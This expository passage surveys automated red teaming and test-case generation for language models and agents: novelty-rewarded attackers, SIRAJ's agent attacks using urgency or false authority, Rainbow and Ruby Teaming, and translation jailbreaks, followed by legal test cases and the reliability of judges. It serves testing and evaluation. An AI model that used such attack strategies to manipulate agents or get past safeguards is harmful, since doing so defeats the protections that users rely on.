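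One setting controls the width of the bell curves. Wide curves favour exploration, while narrow ones favour combinations that resemble earlier successes. Zymet and colleagues gave each policy 10,000 trials, so the budgets were equal. These are the results for Llama 3 70B:

| Policy | Successful attacks | Different requests among them | Average similarity between those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
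| Random combination | 876 | 864 | 0.146 |
| Network, exploring | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.152 |
| Network, exploiting | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.240 |

The exploiting setting found five times as many successes as random combination but only 22% more distinct requests, and it used each successful request about four times. The exploring setting found far fewer successes but the most distinct requests. It is better for a tester who wants to know what is wrong with a model, while the exploiting setting makes more sense for someone who wants many examples of a known weakness to train on.

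The system's exploiting setting more than doubled the success rate against all three target models, while its exploring setting raised the rates by between 35% and 77%. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reported the doubling without limiting it to the exploiting setting.

Zymet and colleagues ran ablations, changing one part of the system at a time, and found that the width setting, the size of the network's input and the kind of embedding mattered most. The network learned faster from embeddings trained to group texts by meaning than from ordinary ones. Against Llama 3.3 70B, giving the network three tactics per request instead of one reduced the exploiting setting's successes from 5,579 to 3,711 but raised the number of different requests from 1,900 to 2,725.

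The network's training also transferred to other models. After training against the weaker Mistral 7B, it succeeded in 18.4% of attempts on Llama 3 70B when exploring and 25.4% when exploiting, with no further training, compared with 8.8% for random combination. A tester could therefore train the network on a cheap model and save queries on an expensive one, though neither Mistral 7B nor Llama 3 70B is recent.

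The system also scored 93.4% against Llama 3 70B on HarmBench, while the best earlier method scored 67.2%. This comparison is weaker because the network had already completed 10,000 training trials against the same model and then got up to 150 attempts at each request. The figures for the other methods also come from an earlier publication.

### Rewarding novelty

A tester can also train the model that writes the cases. Reinforcement learning assigns a reward to each case the attacker model writes, then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward cases more likely. If the reward is 1 for each failure and 0 otherwise, the attacker tends to keep writing the kinds of cases that already cause failures, as we would expect from the refund grid.

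A novelty reward is higher for cases that are less like earlier ones. One measure of novelty is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier success. Suppose the tester adds half of this to a reward of 1 for success. A near copy that succeeds, with a similarity of 0.95, gets 1.025. A success with a similarity of 0.4 gets 1.3. But a strange message that exposes nothing, with a similarity of 0.1, still gets 0.45, so the attacker can collect rewards for nonsense. If the tester multiplies success by novelty instead, the three cases get 0.05, 0.6 and 0.

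The attacker will still learn to exploit the similarity measure. If the measure compares wording, paraphrases of one trick count as new cases. If it compares embeddings, changing day 30 to day 31 barely counts as a difference.

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents, trains an attacker without a novelty reward and gets variety from an earlier step. In that step, a model reads the list of tools an agent can use and works out specific harms, such as leaking a social security number by email. It then writes test cases for each harm one at a time. For each new case, it sees the previous ones and must change either the sequence of tool calls or the source of the danger, which can be a malicious user or something planted in the agent's environment.

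In the second step, the attacker rewrites any case that the agent handled safely. It sees a record of what the agent did, works out why the last version failed, and picks from a library of strategies such as urgency or false authority. Further queries go only to cases that haven't succeeded yet, which is almost the reverse of epsilon-greedy.

The training reward combines success with how faithfully the new version keeps the original's harm, intent and sequence of tool calls, and adds points for following the required format. Because each attack has to stay close to its seed case, varied seeds lead to varied attacks. But the reward doesn't stop the attacker from using the same strategy on every seed.

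Zhou and colleagues tested SIRAJ on 16 agents with a total of 123 tools. Its seeds covered about 2.5 times as many harms and twice as many sequences of tool calls as seeds generated in other ways. They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on successful attacks by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. Training more than doubled the smaller model's success rate, which then exceeded DeepSeek-R1's. They report ablations that support the repeated rewriting, a fixed outline for the attacker's reasoning, and both stages of training.

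Even before training, letting the small model reason before answering raised its success rate against GPT-5 agents from 17.6% to 25.5%. A small attacker makes each case cheaper to write, but the tester still pays for every query to the agent.

### Keeping one winner per cell

Quality-diversity search reserves a place, called a cell, for each kind of case, so a success in one cell can't push out a weaker case in another. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, from 2015. According to *RainbowPlus* (2025), the program picks a stored solution at random, changes it, and finds the cell the result belongs in. It stores the result if that cell is empty or holds something worse.

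Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied this to prompts. Their grid, or archive, has ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling. After filling it with initial prompts, the program repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent prompt from the archive at random and chooses a different cell as the destination, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
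2. A language model rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the destination's risk category and once to fit its attack style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if it shares too much wording with its parent.
4. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge compares the answer with the one drawn by the prompt already in the destination cell. The judge votes several times, with the order swapped.
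5. The prompt that drew the worse answer keeps the cell.

On the refund grid, the parent might be a message from a late customer who claims a manager's approval, and the destination might be the cell for customers who plead without a receipt. If the new message draws a worse reply than the one currently in that cell, it replaces that message. The parent stays in its original cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues compare answers instead of scoring them because no later prompt can outscore one that has reached the top of the scale. Comparison suits offensive or dangerous answers, which vary in severity. Because wrong refunds mostly don't vary in this way, the shop would need another way to rank two failures, such as how often each message causes a wrong refund in five runs.

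After 2,000 rounds, about 92 of the archive's 100 cells held a prompt that worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. This 92% is a share of the cells, not of the 2,000 attempts.

The search did worse in two ablations, one that wrote every new prompt from scratch and one that only rewrote prompts within their own cells. In a separate experiment with trivia questions, reusing old questions filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for writing from scratch. Starting from a working case therefore seems to help the search find different kinds of failure, which is the best argument for modifying cases across cells.

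A third ablation shows that a grid can also fill with similar prompts. Removing the check in step 3 raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the overlap between prompts from 0.42 to 0.79, where 1 means identical wording. Because the categories overlap, slight changes to one effective prompt can fill many cells, so a full grid is evidence of variety only if someone has also compared the texts.

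Samvelyan and colleagues also compared their method, Rainbow Teaming, with PAIR on 100 harmful behaviours. According to one classifier, Rainbow Teaming got harmful answers for 41 of them and PAIR for 11. A stricter classifier counted seven for Rainbow Teaming and one for PAIR. Rainbow Teaming's final set had 1,000 prompts and PAIR's had 2,000, but these sizes don't show whether the two searches used the same number of queries.

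Another experiment shows why a tester should sometimes rerun the search as well as the saved cases. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 of the prompts they had found. After training, only 0.3% of 300 similar prompts held back from training still worked, but a new search ended with a success rate of 39%.

The main drawback of the method is the number of cells. With 100 cells, 2,000 rounds allow an average of 20 attempts at each. A third dimension with ten values would reduce the average to two. The tester also has to choose the dimensions in advance, and the grid has no separate cell for a kind of failure that those dimensions don't distinguish.

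### Adding a memory to the grid

Rainbow Teaming discards a prompt as soon as a better one replaces it. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) stores the last three successful changes for each cell, each with a short critique of how well the prompt drew out the intended harm. It gives all three changes and their critiques to the model that rewrites prompts.

Toh and colleagues ran Ruby Teaming and their own version of Rainbow Teaming for 3,000 rounds each against Llama 2 7B. Ruby Teaming's archive reached a success rate of 74%, compared with 54% for Rainbow Teaming, although Ruby Teaming made extra calls to the model that wrote the critiques. They couldn't reproduce the original Rainbow Teaming results, which they mainly attribute to using a rewriting model with 7 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. The 20-point gain is therefore reasonable evidence that their addition helps,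 but 74% is still below the original's 92%.

They measured diversity by how evenly the successes were spread over 11 risk categories. Shannon's evenness index, which is 1 when every category has the same number, rose from 0.89 to 0.95. Simpson's diversity index, the chance that two successes picked at random belong to different categories, rose from 0.87 to 0.90. Its maximum with 11 categories is about 0.91, reached when the spread is perfectly even, so it had little room to improve. Neither index measures differences in wording, so 11 near copies, one in each category, would score the maximum on both.

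Toh and colleagues also varied the size of the memory. After 1,000 rounds, the success rate was 62% with two stored prompts, 65% with three and 49% with four. There is no obvious reason for a fourth prompt to lower the rate so much, so chance may explain part of the drop. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the stored prompts from that of the critiques, so either could account for most of the gain.

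### Putting constraints on the whole set

The program of 1980 applied its constraints to one example at a time. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, apply them to the whole collection. They look for a set of prompts *A* that meets these conditions:

maximise the total weighted severity of the failures that *A* exposes

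subject to: size of *A* ≤ N, diversity of *A* ≥ δ, coverage of *A* ≥ γ

Coverage here is the share of threat categories in which at least one prompt exposes a failure. On the refund grid, 90 messages about opened boxes would have the highest total but violate both other constraints.

The system approximates a solution to this problem. It writes initial prompts for each of six categories, such as leaking data or misusing tools, then changes their words, syntax or context. It keeps any new version that exposes a more serious failure or adds something different, and stops when the budget runs out or coverage stops improving.

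Allowed the same number of queries to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the system found 47 confirmed failures. AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method, found 23, a set of attack templates found 18, and human experts found 12. The comparison is fair for the automated methods but less informative for the experts, because people are limited mainly by time, and the query limit prevents them from making up for slow writing by trying more inputs.

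Wei and colleagues report that, in ablations, the diversity constraint stopped the search from repeating one template and the coverage constraint stopped it from neglecting whole categories. A detector that compared meanings also caught failures that keyword rules missed.

If γ is 1, the coverage constraint requires the search to find a failure in every category, which is impossible if the model has no failures in one of them. A program that keeps trying will use its remaining queries on that category, and the first "failure" it reports there may be a detector error. The shop's tester could instead require a minimum number of queries in each cell and record, for example, that 50 plain requests without a receipt produced no wrong refund.

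## Legal cases as tests for language models

Unlike HYPO, a language model can change a legally relevant fact in a case written in ordinary prose. Researchers now use models both to write hypothetical cases and to answer them. The law is a good field for this work because lawyers usually write down why a fact matters, which helps a tester decide whether changing that fact should change the answer.

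### Varying a question along an expert's dimension

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Case Repositories* collecting cases to guide AI systems where general principles are too vague. Each case is a question that someone might ask a chatbot. A complete entry also records which kinds of answer are appropriate, so it can serve as a test case as well as a precedent for the model to follow.

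Many of the 33 seed cases about law come from a legal advice forum on Reddit. In one case, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users asks what the company's legal strategy should include. The games are free, but the company sells extras, shows ads and sells user data, as its terms of service disclose.

Legal experts named five dimensions that affect how a chatbot should answer: where the company operates, whether its ad providers also collect data, whether children play the games, what kind of data the company collects, and how it words its terms. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the seed case, one dimension and a step size, *n*. The step size sets the number of variants, and a larger *n* should also make the steps between them finer. For the ad providers' data collection and *n* = 3, GPT-4 wrote three versions:

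1. The ad providers collect no data.
2. The ad providers collect data but don't share it with the company.
3. The ad providers collect data and share it with the company.

These are sensible steps, and a lawyer might give different advice at each one. But GPT-4 also changed the owner's question from one about legal strategy in general to one about privacy law, advertising rules and user consent in all three variants. Every variant would therefore prompt a chatbot to address consent, even if it had omitted consent from its answer to the seed case. A tester can compare the variants with one another more safely than with the seed.

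HYPO's dimensions recorded which direction helped the plaintiff, but the experts' dimensions only name what matters. They don't determine the point along a dimension at which a chatbot should stop giving general advice and, for example, ask a follow-up question. In the proposed process, members of the public make that judgment by rating each of five styles of answer, from a content warning to specific advice with facts, for appropriateness and possible harm. They can also correct variants that make no sense. Feng and colleagues were still working out how to tell when they had enough ratings. Their examples show that GPT-4 can move a case along a dimension, but not how often the variants are sound or how far the public agrees about the answers.

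*(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes the expert workshops in more detail. The 20 participants included 12 attorneys and four law professors. Each participant picked two to four cases from a list of 20, chose suitable response strategies from a set of seven or wrote their own, and noted what influenced the choice. The groups then discussed their reasons for about half an hour.

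The researchers drew 25 dimensions from these discussions, covering the user, the question, the AI system's abilities and the effects on society. One expert pointed out that ten US states had their own privacy statutes, so the right answer could depend on where the user lived. Others asked whether the user was a minor, or could realistically get a lawyer. Users often leave such facts out, and some experts wanted the chatbot to ask for them. In general, the experts preferred that a chatbot give relevant information rather than a definitive legal judgment.

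The workshops were better suited to identifying relevant dimensions than to deciding the right answers. If 20 people each examine two to four cases, they produce 40 to 80 readings, an average of 1.2 to 2.4 for each of the 33 cases. One attorney's reading can show that a child's age matters, but it isn't enough to establish the expected behaviour for a disputed question.

### Keeping the facts and changing the rule

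A tester can also keep the facts the same and change the law. Doyle and Tucker do this in *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember* by using questions on which American states disagree. Most states may follow one rule (the majority rule) while a few follow another (the minority rule). Doyle and Tucker add a hypothetical rule that no state has adopted. A model has probably read far more text that applies the majority rule, so it may give the usual answer without applying the rule in the prompt.

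The legal test cases cover damages, noncompete agreements and hearsay. A noncompete agreement stops an employee from working for a competitor. California refuses to enforce nearly all of them, while most states enforce those they consider reasonable. Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it asserts, and courts generally exclude it. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the federal rule with two examples. If a witness testifies that Susan told her Tom was in town, that is hearsay when a lawyer uses it to prove that Tom was in town. If Arthur told Bill in English that he thought Mary had robbed the bank, that is not hearsay when a lawyer uses it to prove that Arthur knew English.

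For each area, Doyle and Tucker wrote 8 to 12 straightforward sets of facts, chosen so that changing the rule changes the outcome. Each prompt contains an instruction to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, one of the three rules, and a set of facts. A model that applied the rule it was given should do equally well with all three.

The models did best on majority rules, followed by hypothetical rules and then minority rules. Doyle and Tucker conclude that success on a legal task may depend on how closely the task resembles the training data, and that common rules may interfere with uncommon ones that contradict them.

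The models' higher accuracy under majority rules fits the first conclusion. Familiarity alone can't explain the other results, because minority rules came last and hypothetical rules are the least familiar. Interference from the common rule could explain why models did badly under minority rules, but a hypothetical rule can contradict the common rule too. Perhaps an obviously strange rule makes a model rely more on the prompt, or perhaps the hypothetical rules were simpler to apply. Each area has at most 12 sets of facts, so one extra mistake changes a model's accuracy under a rule by at least eight percentage points. The order of minority and hypothetical rules could therefore change in a larger test.

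Testing models on unusual cases is a less precise way to look for the same problem. *ASP2LJ* (2025) compares results on 420 ordinary Chinese cases and 120 rare ones. GPT-4 identified the right criminal charge in 88.1% of the ordinary cases at first instance (before any appeal) and 83.5% of the rare ones. Its score for civil and administrative judgments fell much further, from 0.476 to 0.186, where 1 is perfect. But the rare cases involved an average of 6.9 legal articles, compared with 3.7 for the others, so they were probably more complicated as well as less familiar. Doyle and Tucker avoid this difference in complexity by keeping the facts the same.

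A hypothetical rule is also less likely to have appeared in training data, at least until somebody publishes the test. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) found that contamination, the presence of test material in that data, can inflate models' scores on tax law.

The shop can use the same method. An assistant might refuse a request on day 31 only because shops commonly allow 30 days for returns. The tester can change the instructions to allow only 23 days and send an otherwise valid request from day 26. The assistant should refuse it under the changed instructions and pay under the original ones. If it pays both times, it may be following common practice instead of the shop's policy.

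### Removing one condition of a crime

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, changed the facts of cases while keeping the law fixed to study what they call guilty bias, in which a model still predicts that a criminal charge holds after an edit has removed its legal basis. Their dataset, CAIL-MC, contains 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases covering 261 charges. The cases in each pair concern the same charge and share nearly all their facts, but they differ in one decisive condition, so the charge holds in only one.

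Each edit belongs to one of three stages of legal reasoning, so a tester who knows the stage can see why the verdict should change. Of the edits, 35.7% concern the first stage, whether the person did what the offence describes. Another 17.8% concern the second, whether the act was unlawful, which self-defence, for example, can rule out. The remaining 46.5% concern the third, whether the person was culpable, which a severe mental disorder may rule out.

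To make the pairs, Wang and colleagues started with real cases and removed wording that gave away the outcome. They planned which condition to alter, and a language model then wrote the altered case. They used automated checks on its facts and law, and criminal-law annotators inspected a sample from each kind of case. They also kept all variants of a source case together, so that a model couldn't train on one version and be tested on a near copy.

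PROSE is a method for changing a model's weights so that the model drops unsupported guilty verdicts but keeps supported ones. Wang and colleagues tested it on the pairs for which the original model had found the charge established both times. They counted how often each method corrected the wrong verdict, how often it preserved the right one, and how often it did both.

They built a second test from two other collections, with four versions of each case: the full facts, a shorter version with enough facts to support the charge, a version that lacks decisive support, and a bare accusation. The charge should hold only in the first two versions. The short but sufficient version catches models that treat any short description as weak evidence.

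These results are for Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. The last two columns come from LeCaRD, one of the collections in the second test.

| Method | Wrong guilty verdicts corrected | Right guilty verdicts kept | Both | Unsupported charges accepted (LeCaRD) | Supported charges rejected (LeCaRD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | | | 85.0% | 3.6% |
| Ordinary training on the pairs | 96.3% | 100% | 96.3% | 94.3% | 6.4% |
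| OBJECTION | 89.1% | 61.6% | 53.8% | 15.0% | 37.9% |
| PROSE | 85.3% | 90.8% | 76.3% | 45.7% | 13.6% |

OBJECTION gives the model a simulated lawyer who challenges each step towards a guilty verdict. It corrected more wrong verdicts than PROSE did, but it also overturned more than a third of the right ones. Someone who tested only the unsupported cases would have preferred OBJECTION. On LeCaRD, it accepted far fewer unsupported charges than PROSE and was still slightly more accurate overall, at 73.6% against 70.4%. The choice between them depends partly on which kind of mistake is worse, and most people would say that in criminal law a wrongful conviction is worse.

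After ordinary training on the pairs, the model was nearly perfect on new pairs, but on LeCaRD it accepted unsupported charges even more often than before. Wang and colleagues suspect that it had learned shortcuts specific to how they made the pairs. If a model wrote all the altered cases, for instance, they could share phrases that reveal the answer. Keeping the test cases out of the training data doesn't prevent this, because new cases made the same way have the same peculiarities. If the shop's developer trains the assistant on pairs from a template, the tester needs some pairs from a different source.

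The results are limited to two fairly small models and Chinese criminal law, and the second test used only 70 source cases from LeCaRD and 200 from the other collection. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that legal review can't remove every error in the altered cases.

### Writing a case from its factors

A tester can also choose the legally relevant facts first and have a model write a story around them. This needs some care, because a realistic case can still lack an expected behaviour to test against. In *ASP2LJ*, GPT-4o wrote facts, a claim and a defence based on a few randomly chosen articles of Chinese law. It also discarded cases that were too simple or anomalous, and three law students helped check the rest. In a sample of 500, 99% were correct. But the cases contain no judgment, because they were meant to give simulated lawyers something to argue about.

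Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, generated cases together with the information needed to compute an answer. The cases are credit card applications, described by the kind of factors that CATO used for trade secrets. Five factors favour the applicant, such as a stable job, and five count against the applicant, such as missed payments. The ten factors have 1,023 non-empty combinations.

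For each combination, a language model writes a short scenario without using the factors' own words or revealing the decision. Given a second prompt, a model lists the factors present in the scenario. If the list matches the original combination, the program keeps the scenario. Otherwise, it generates another, up to ten times, and skips the combination if none matches.

One scenario had to include only two factors from the list: low debt relative to income and a history of late payments. The model wrote about Sarah, a middle-aged woman with manageable expenses and a few overdue bills from years ago, who applies to a bank that is new to her. Her age rules out the factor "young age", and the new bank rules out an existing good relationship.

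This repeated check should catch a scenario that omits Sarah's late bills. It could still miss a mistake if the model misunderstands a factor the same way when writing and reading. The skipped combinations also leave gaps, probably where the facts are hardest to fit into one believable story, and a model may fail on those cases.

The expected answer comes from a formal procedure that compares the new case with earlier ones. Suppose a bank rejected one applicant with a limited credit history and approved another who had a limited credit history and a low income but also a long, stable employment record. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The second precedent doesn't apply because the new applicant has neither the low income nor the employment record. The first precedent does apply, so the expected answer is rejection.

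The applicant's lawyer would object that the first applicant had no such relationship with the bank. The procedure ignores this difference because no earlier decision depended on it. The procedure's answer is correct by its own definition, but an expert could reasonably disagree. If no precedent applies, the procedure returns a default outcome. A model that writes legal arguments should instead report that it found no support for the client. A tester can check this by removing every relevant precedent from the material and seeing whether the model invents one.

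Fungwacharakorn and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the outcome. In one, a model read all the cases in a single prompt. In the other, models decided which precedents applied and which factors they contained, and a program worked out the result. The second way did better only when the new case had many factors. Models seem able to handle simple comparisons on their own but need more help as the number of factors grows. This was an early experiment with invented cases, and real decisions are much longer and messier.

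### Simulating a Supreme Court hearing

Advocates rehearse for hearings in moot courts, where other lawyers play the judges. Rehearsals with former judges are expensive, so *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Kylie Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could generate the judges' questions. The study used transcripts from 62 US Supreme Court cases argued in the first half of 2024. The model received the facts, the legal question, the argument so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, and had to write what that justice would say.

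There is no single correct question to ask, so Zhang and colleagues measured realism and usefulness separately. For realism, people compared two questions, each either real or simulated, and picked the more realistic one. With ties counted as half a win, questions from an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro won 55.6% of their comparisons, those from GPT-4o won 51.0%, and the justices' actual questions won 41.1%.

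This doesn't mean that the models were better justices. Real justices spend some of their time on procedural remarks, while the researchers had told the models to probe the argument. Also, none of the people making the comparisons had argued before an appellate court, and an experienced advocate might have chosen differently.

A second test of realism produced much worse results. Zhang and colleagues changed the advocate's last answer so that a justice ought to object to it. Depending on the version, the advocate broke the rules of courtroom behaviour, made political remarks that contradicted the justice's known views, or argued for the other side. The simulated justices objected to fewer than 40% of the breaches of courtroom behaviour, and to fewer than 10% of the political remarks and changes of side. Missing so many changes of side suggests that the simulators weren't following the argument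 very critically.

To measure usefulness, Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the questions covered the legal issues raised in the real hearings. Each simulator responded to each of 30 opening statements 27 times, three times as each of the nine justices. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the issues. When a question had to address every part of an issue to count, the best simulator covered 41%. The measure does not penalize irrelevant questions, so it is a better guide to a long series of rehearsals than to any one question.

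The simulated justices also varied their questions less than the real justices did, concentrating on one or two types under each of three ways of classifying questions. A lawyer who trained only with the simulator could come to expect a narrower range of questions than real justices ask.

Zhang and colleagues also planted ten types of flaw in the advocates' arguments. The best models caught more than 80% of the examples for seven of the types, but all the models had trouble spotting misused numbers and samples. If the shop uses a model to look for flaws in its refund policy, someone should still check the dates and amounts by hand.

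The measures often gave conflicting results. When the researchers classified the tone of the questions, the simulated justices sounded more combative than the real ones, but they rarely objected when an advocate changed sides. One version of gpt-oss-120b ranked first of eight for covering legal issues but seventh in the human comparisons. It often mistook which side the advocate represented, so its questions could mention the right issues and still make no sense in context.

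These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether practising with the simulator helps people argue cases better.

### When experts disagree

A written legal reason makes it easier to see what a case tests, but experts can still disagree about the answer, partly because some laws leave more to judgment than others. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) explains the difference between a rule, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and a standard, such as the duty to take reasonable care. A program can compute whether a driver exceeded the limit, but to decide whether a grocery store took reasonable care over a spill, someone has to judge how quickly the store should have cleaned it up.

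Even the word "reasonable" could refer here to how long stores usually take or how long they ought to take. If most stores are slow, the two meanings give different answers, and a tester has to choose one before marking a model wrong. The shop would have the same problem if it promised refunds for faults that customers reported "within a reasonable time".

The wording of a question can also affect the result. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) gave language models 138 scenarios about disputed insurance contracts in different forms, and compared the models' answers with people's judgments. The models' interpretations were unstable and matched people's judgments poorly. A model's answer to a single version of a disputed question is therefore weak evidence of what it would decide.

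*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept the same outcome without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it. These agreements let judges with different values decide a case together, but they may not extend to variants of the case, so a tester's edit can turn agreement into disagreement.

Suppose two managers both refuse a refund for a kettle in a torn box, one because the shop can't sell it as new and the other because the customer may have used it. If the tester adds an intact factory seal around the kettle, only the first manager's reason still applies. The tester should therefore record each manager's reason as well as the verdict, and ask the managers again whenever an edit affects one of those reasons.

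A program can also search for such disagreements. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) starts with several formal versions of the same EU legal provision, all written by language models. It compares two versions and finds a minimal set of facts on which the provision applies under one version but not the other. A language model then turns these facts into a concrete scenario and explains the disagreement as a question of legal interpretation, which a person can consider without reading formal logic.

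This resembles constrained example generation, with disagreement between two readings of the law as the constraint. For the shop, "unopened" could mean that the outer packaging is intact, or only that the inner seal is unbroken. The program would produce the kettle with a torn box and an intact seal, bought within 30 days and with a receipt. The managers can then decide that case before the tester uses it to judge the assistant.

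## Checking that a case is valid and a failure is real

A generated test can give a wrong result because the case no longer tests what the tester intended, or because the judge misread the response. Either mistake can produce a false alarm or hide a real failure. All four combinations can happen with the refund assistant.

| | False alarm | False pass |
|---|---|---|
| The case is invalid | A program rewords "30 days ago" as "over 30 days ago". The assistant rightly refuses, but the tester still expects a refund. | A program turns a demand for money back on opened headphones into a question about the returns policy. The assistant explains the policy and pays nothing, so it passes, although the customer never asked for a refund. |
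| The judge is wrong | The assistant replies, "I can't issue the refund you asked for." A judge that searches for "issue the refund" records a payment. | The assistant refuses to refund opened headphones but sends a gift card for the full price. The judge checks only card payments. |

A better judge can't fix an invalid case. In the "over 30 days" example, even a judge that interprets the reply without error will report a failure, because it compares the reply with the wrong expected behaviour.

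*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls an agent's task valid if a program can check whether the agent succeeded and if the recorded correct outcome follows from the task. This works for a case written from scratch, but it is too weak for an edited one. The question about the returns policy meets both conditions, since a program can check that the assistant paid nothing and paying nothing was right, but it no longer tests the rule about opened boxes. A tester who edits cases also has to check that each one still tests what its seed was meant to test.

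### Exact checks

An exact check compares a definite result, such as a payment record, with its expected value. This avoids errors of interpretation, but the check can still miss failures in anything it doesn't cover.

τ-bench, a set of test cases in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers, mainly checks the state of a database after the conversation. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a case in which a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. If the ticket is non-refundable, the agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing at all leaves it unchanged too, and passes. Such an agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. The shop's payment ledger has the same weakness, because it stays empty whether the assistant refuses politely or crashes. The tester should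 also check that the reply gives the right reason.

Exact checks can also reject correct solutions. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed the 74 on which the models disagreed and 30 of the others. The researchers concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 runs, the agent had done the task but the check rejected its solution. In the other seven, the task was broken. For example, one task was to report the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery information. Another five runs were too poorly documented to settle.

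The error rate depended on what the check examined. WebArena's checks, which rely partly on matching an agent's answer to expected text, wrongly rejected five of 23 runs. WorkArena's checks examine particular fields in business records, and Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among its 24 runs. Checking the shop's ledger is more like WorkArena's method, which is encouraging, but a check with a 10% error rate would still make no errors in 24 runs about 8% of the time. Dong and colleagues examined only runs recorded as failures, so their audit can't show how often these checks pass an agent that failed.

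### Responses that comply but give nothing useful

Many published attacks are jailbreaks, which are meant to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. An easy way to judge them is to search each response for phrases such as "I can't help" and count the attack as a success if none appears. But a response that doesn't refuse may still give the attacker nothing useful.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, came across this when they tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4. The attack simply translated harmful questions into Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 did respond, but mostly with vague or incoherent text. They proposed a judge that asks a language model whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is:

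score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 or 0. The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, then rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with the lowest rating on both. A willing answer with a 2 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.38.

To test this judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses from four models and took the middle rating as correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, these were the errors of some of the judges they compared:

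| Judge | Average over- or underestimate of success | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 with a general question about harm | +0.21 | 0.26 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 |
| StrongREJECT questions | +0.01 | 0.08 |

The phrase search also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the ranking from human ratings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. StrongREJECT's correlation was 0.85.

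Souly and colleagues found a reason for this. They ran 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that already answers harmful requests, so an attack could change only the quality of its answers. The attacks that best stopped other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. These attacks also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions. A judge that checks only for refusals therefore gives the highest scores to attacks that often make answers worse.

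*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on small open models, where phrase searches were still misleading. An attack that translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a phrase search, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

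The classifier's count didn't always fall between the other two. For an attack that wrapped requests in a science-fiction story, it found no successes in 150 cases, while the Qwen3 judge found 56. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check the Qwen3 judge against independent human labels, so its 2.7% could be wrong too. The 31 translations are the firmest evidence here, because a translated question is clearly not an answer.

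### Model judges and panels

StrongREJECT's good results came from particular models and attacks, and a judge can do much worse on responses unlike those its developers checked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with five ways of obtaining harmful responses from four open models. The researchers first ran a version of the StrongREJECT judge on the responses and then had people label 6,642 that it had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed about only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round, but it also says that labels became rarer as the harm increased, which fits the counts.)

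The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges averaged between 50% and 60% accuracy, and one fell to 45% on responses that a Llama model gave to unmodified requests. Changing the score at which a judge called a response harmful didn't solve the problem.

The title overstates the result a little, because one judge had already labelled every response in the sample harmful. That left few obvious refusals, which are easy to recognise. The judges would presumably be right more often across all of a model's responses. But a tester mainly needs a judge for the doubtful ones, and a second automatic judge helped very little with those.

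A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time when they all misjudge the same responses. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were closer to sharing the same errors. When three of the four judges misjudged a response, the fourth was usually wrong too. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

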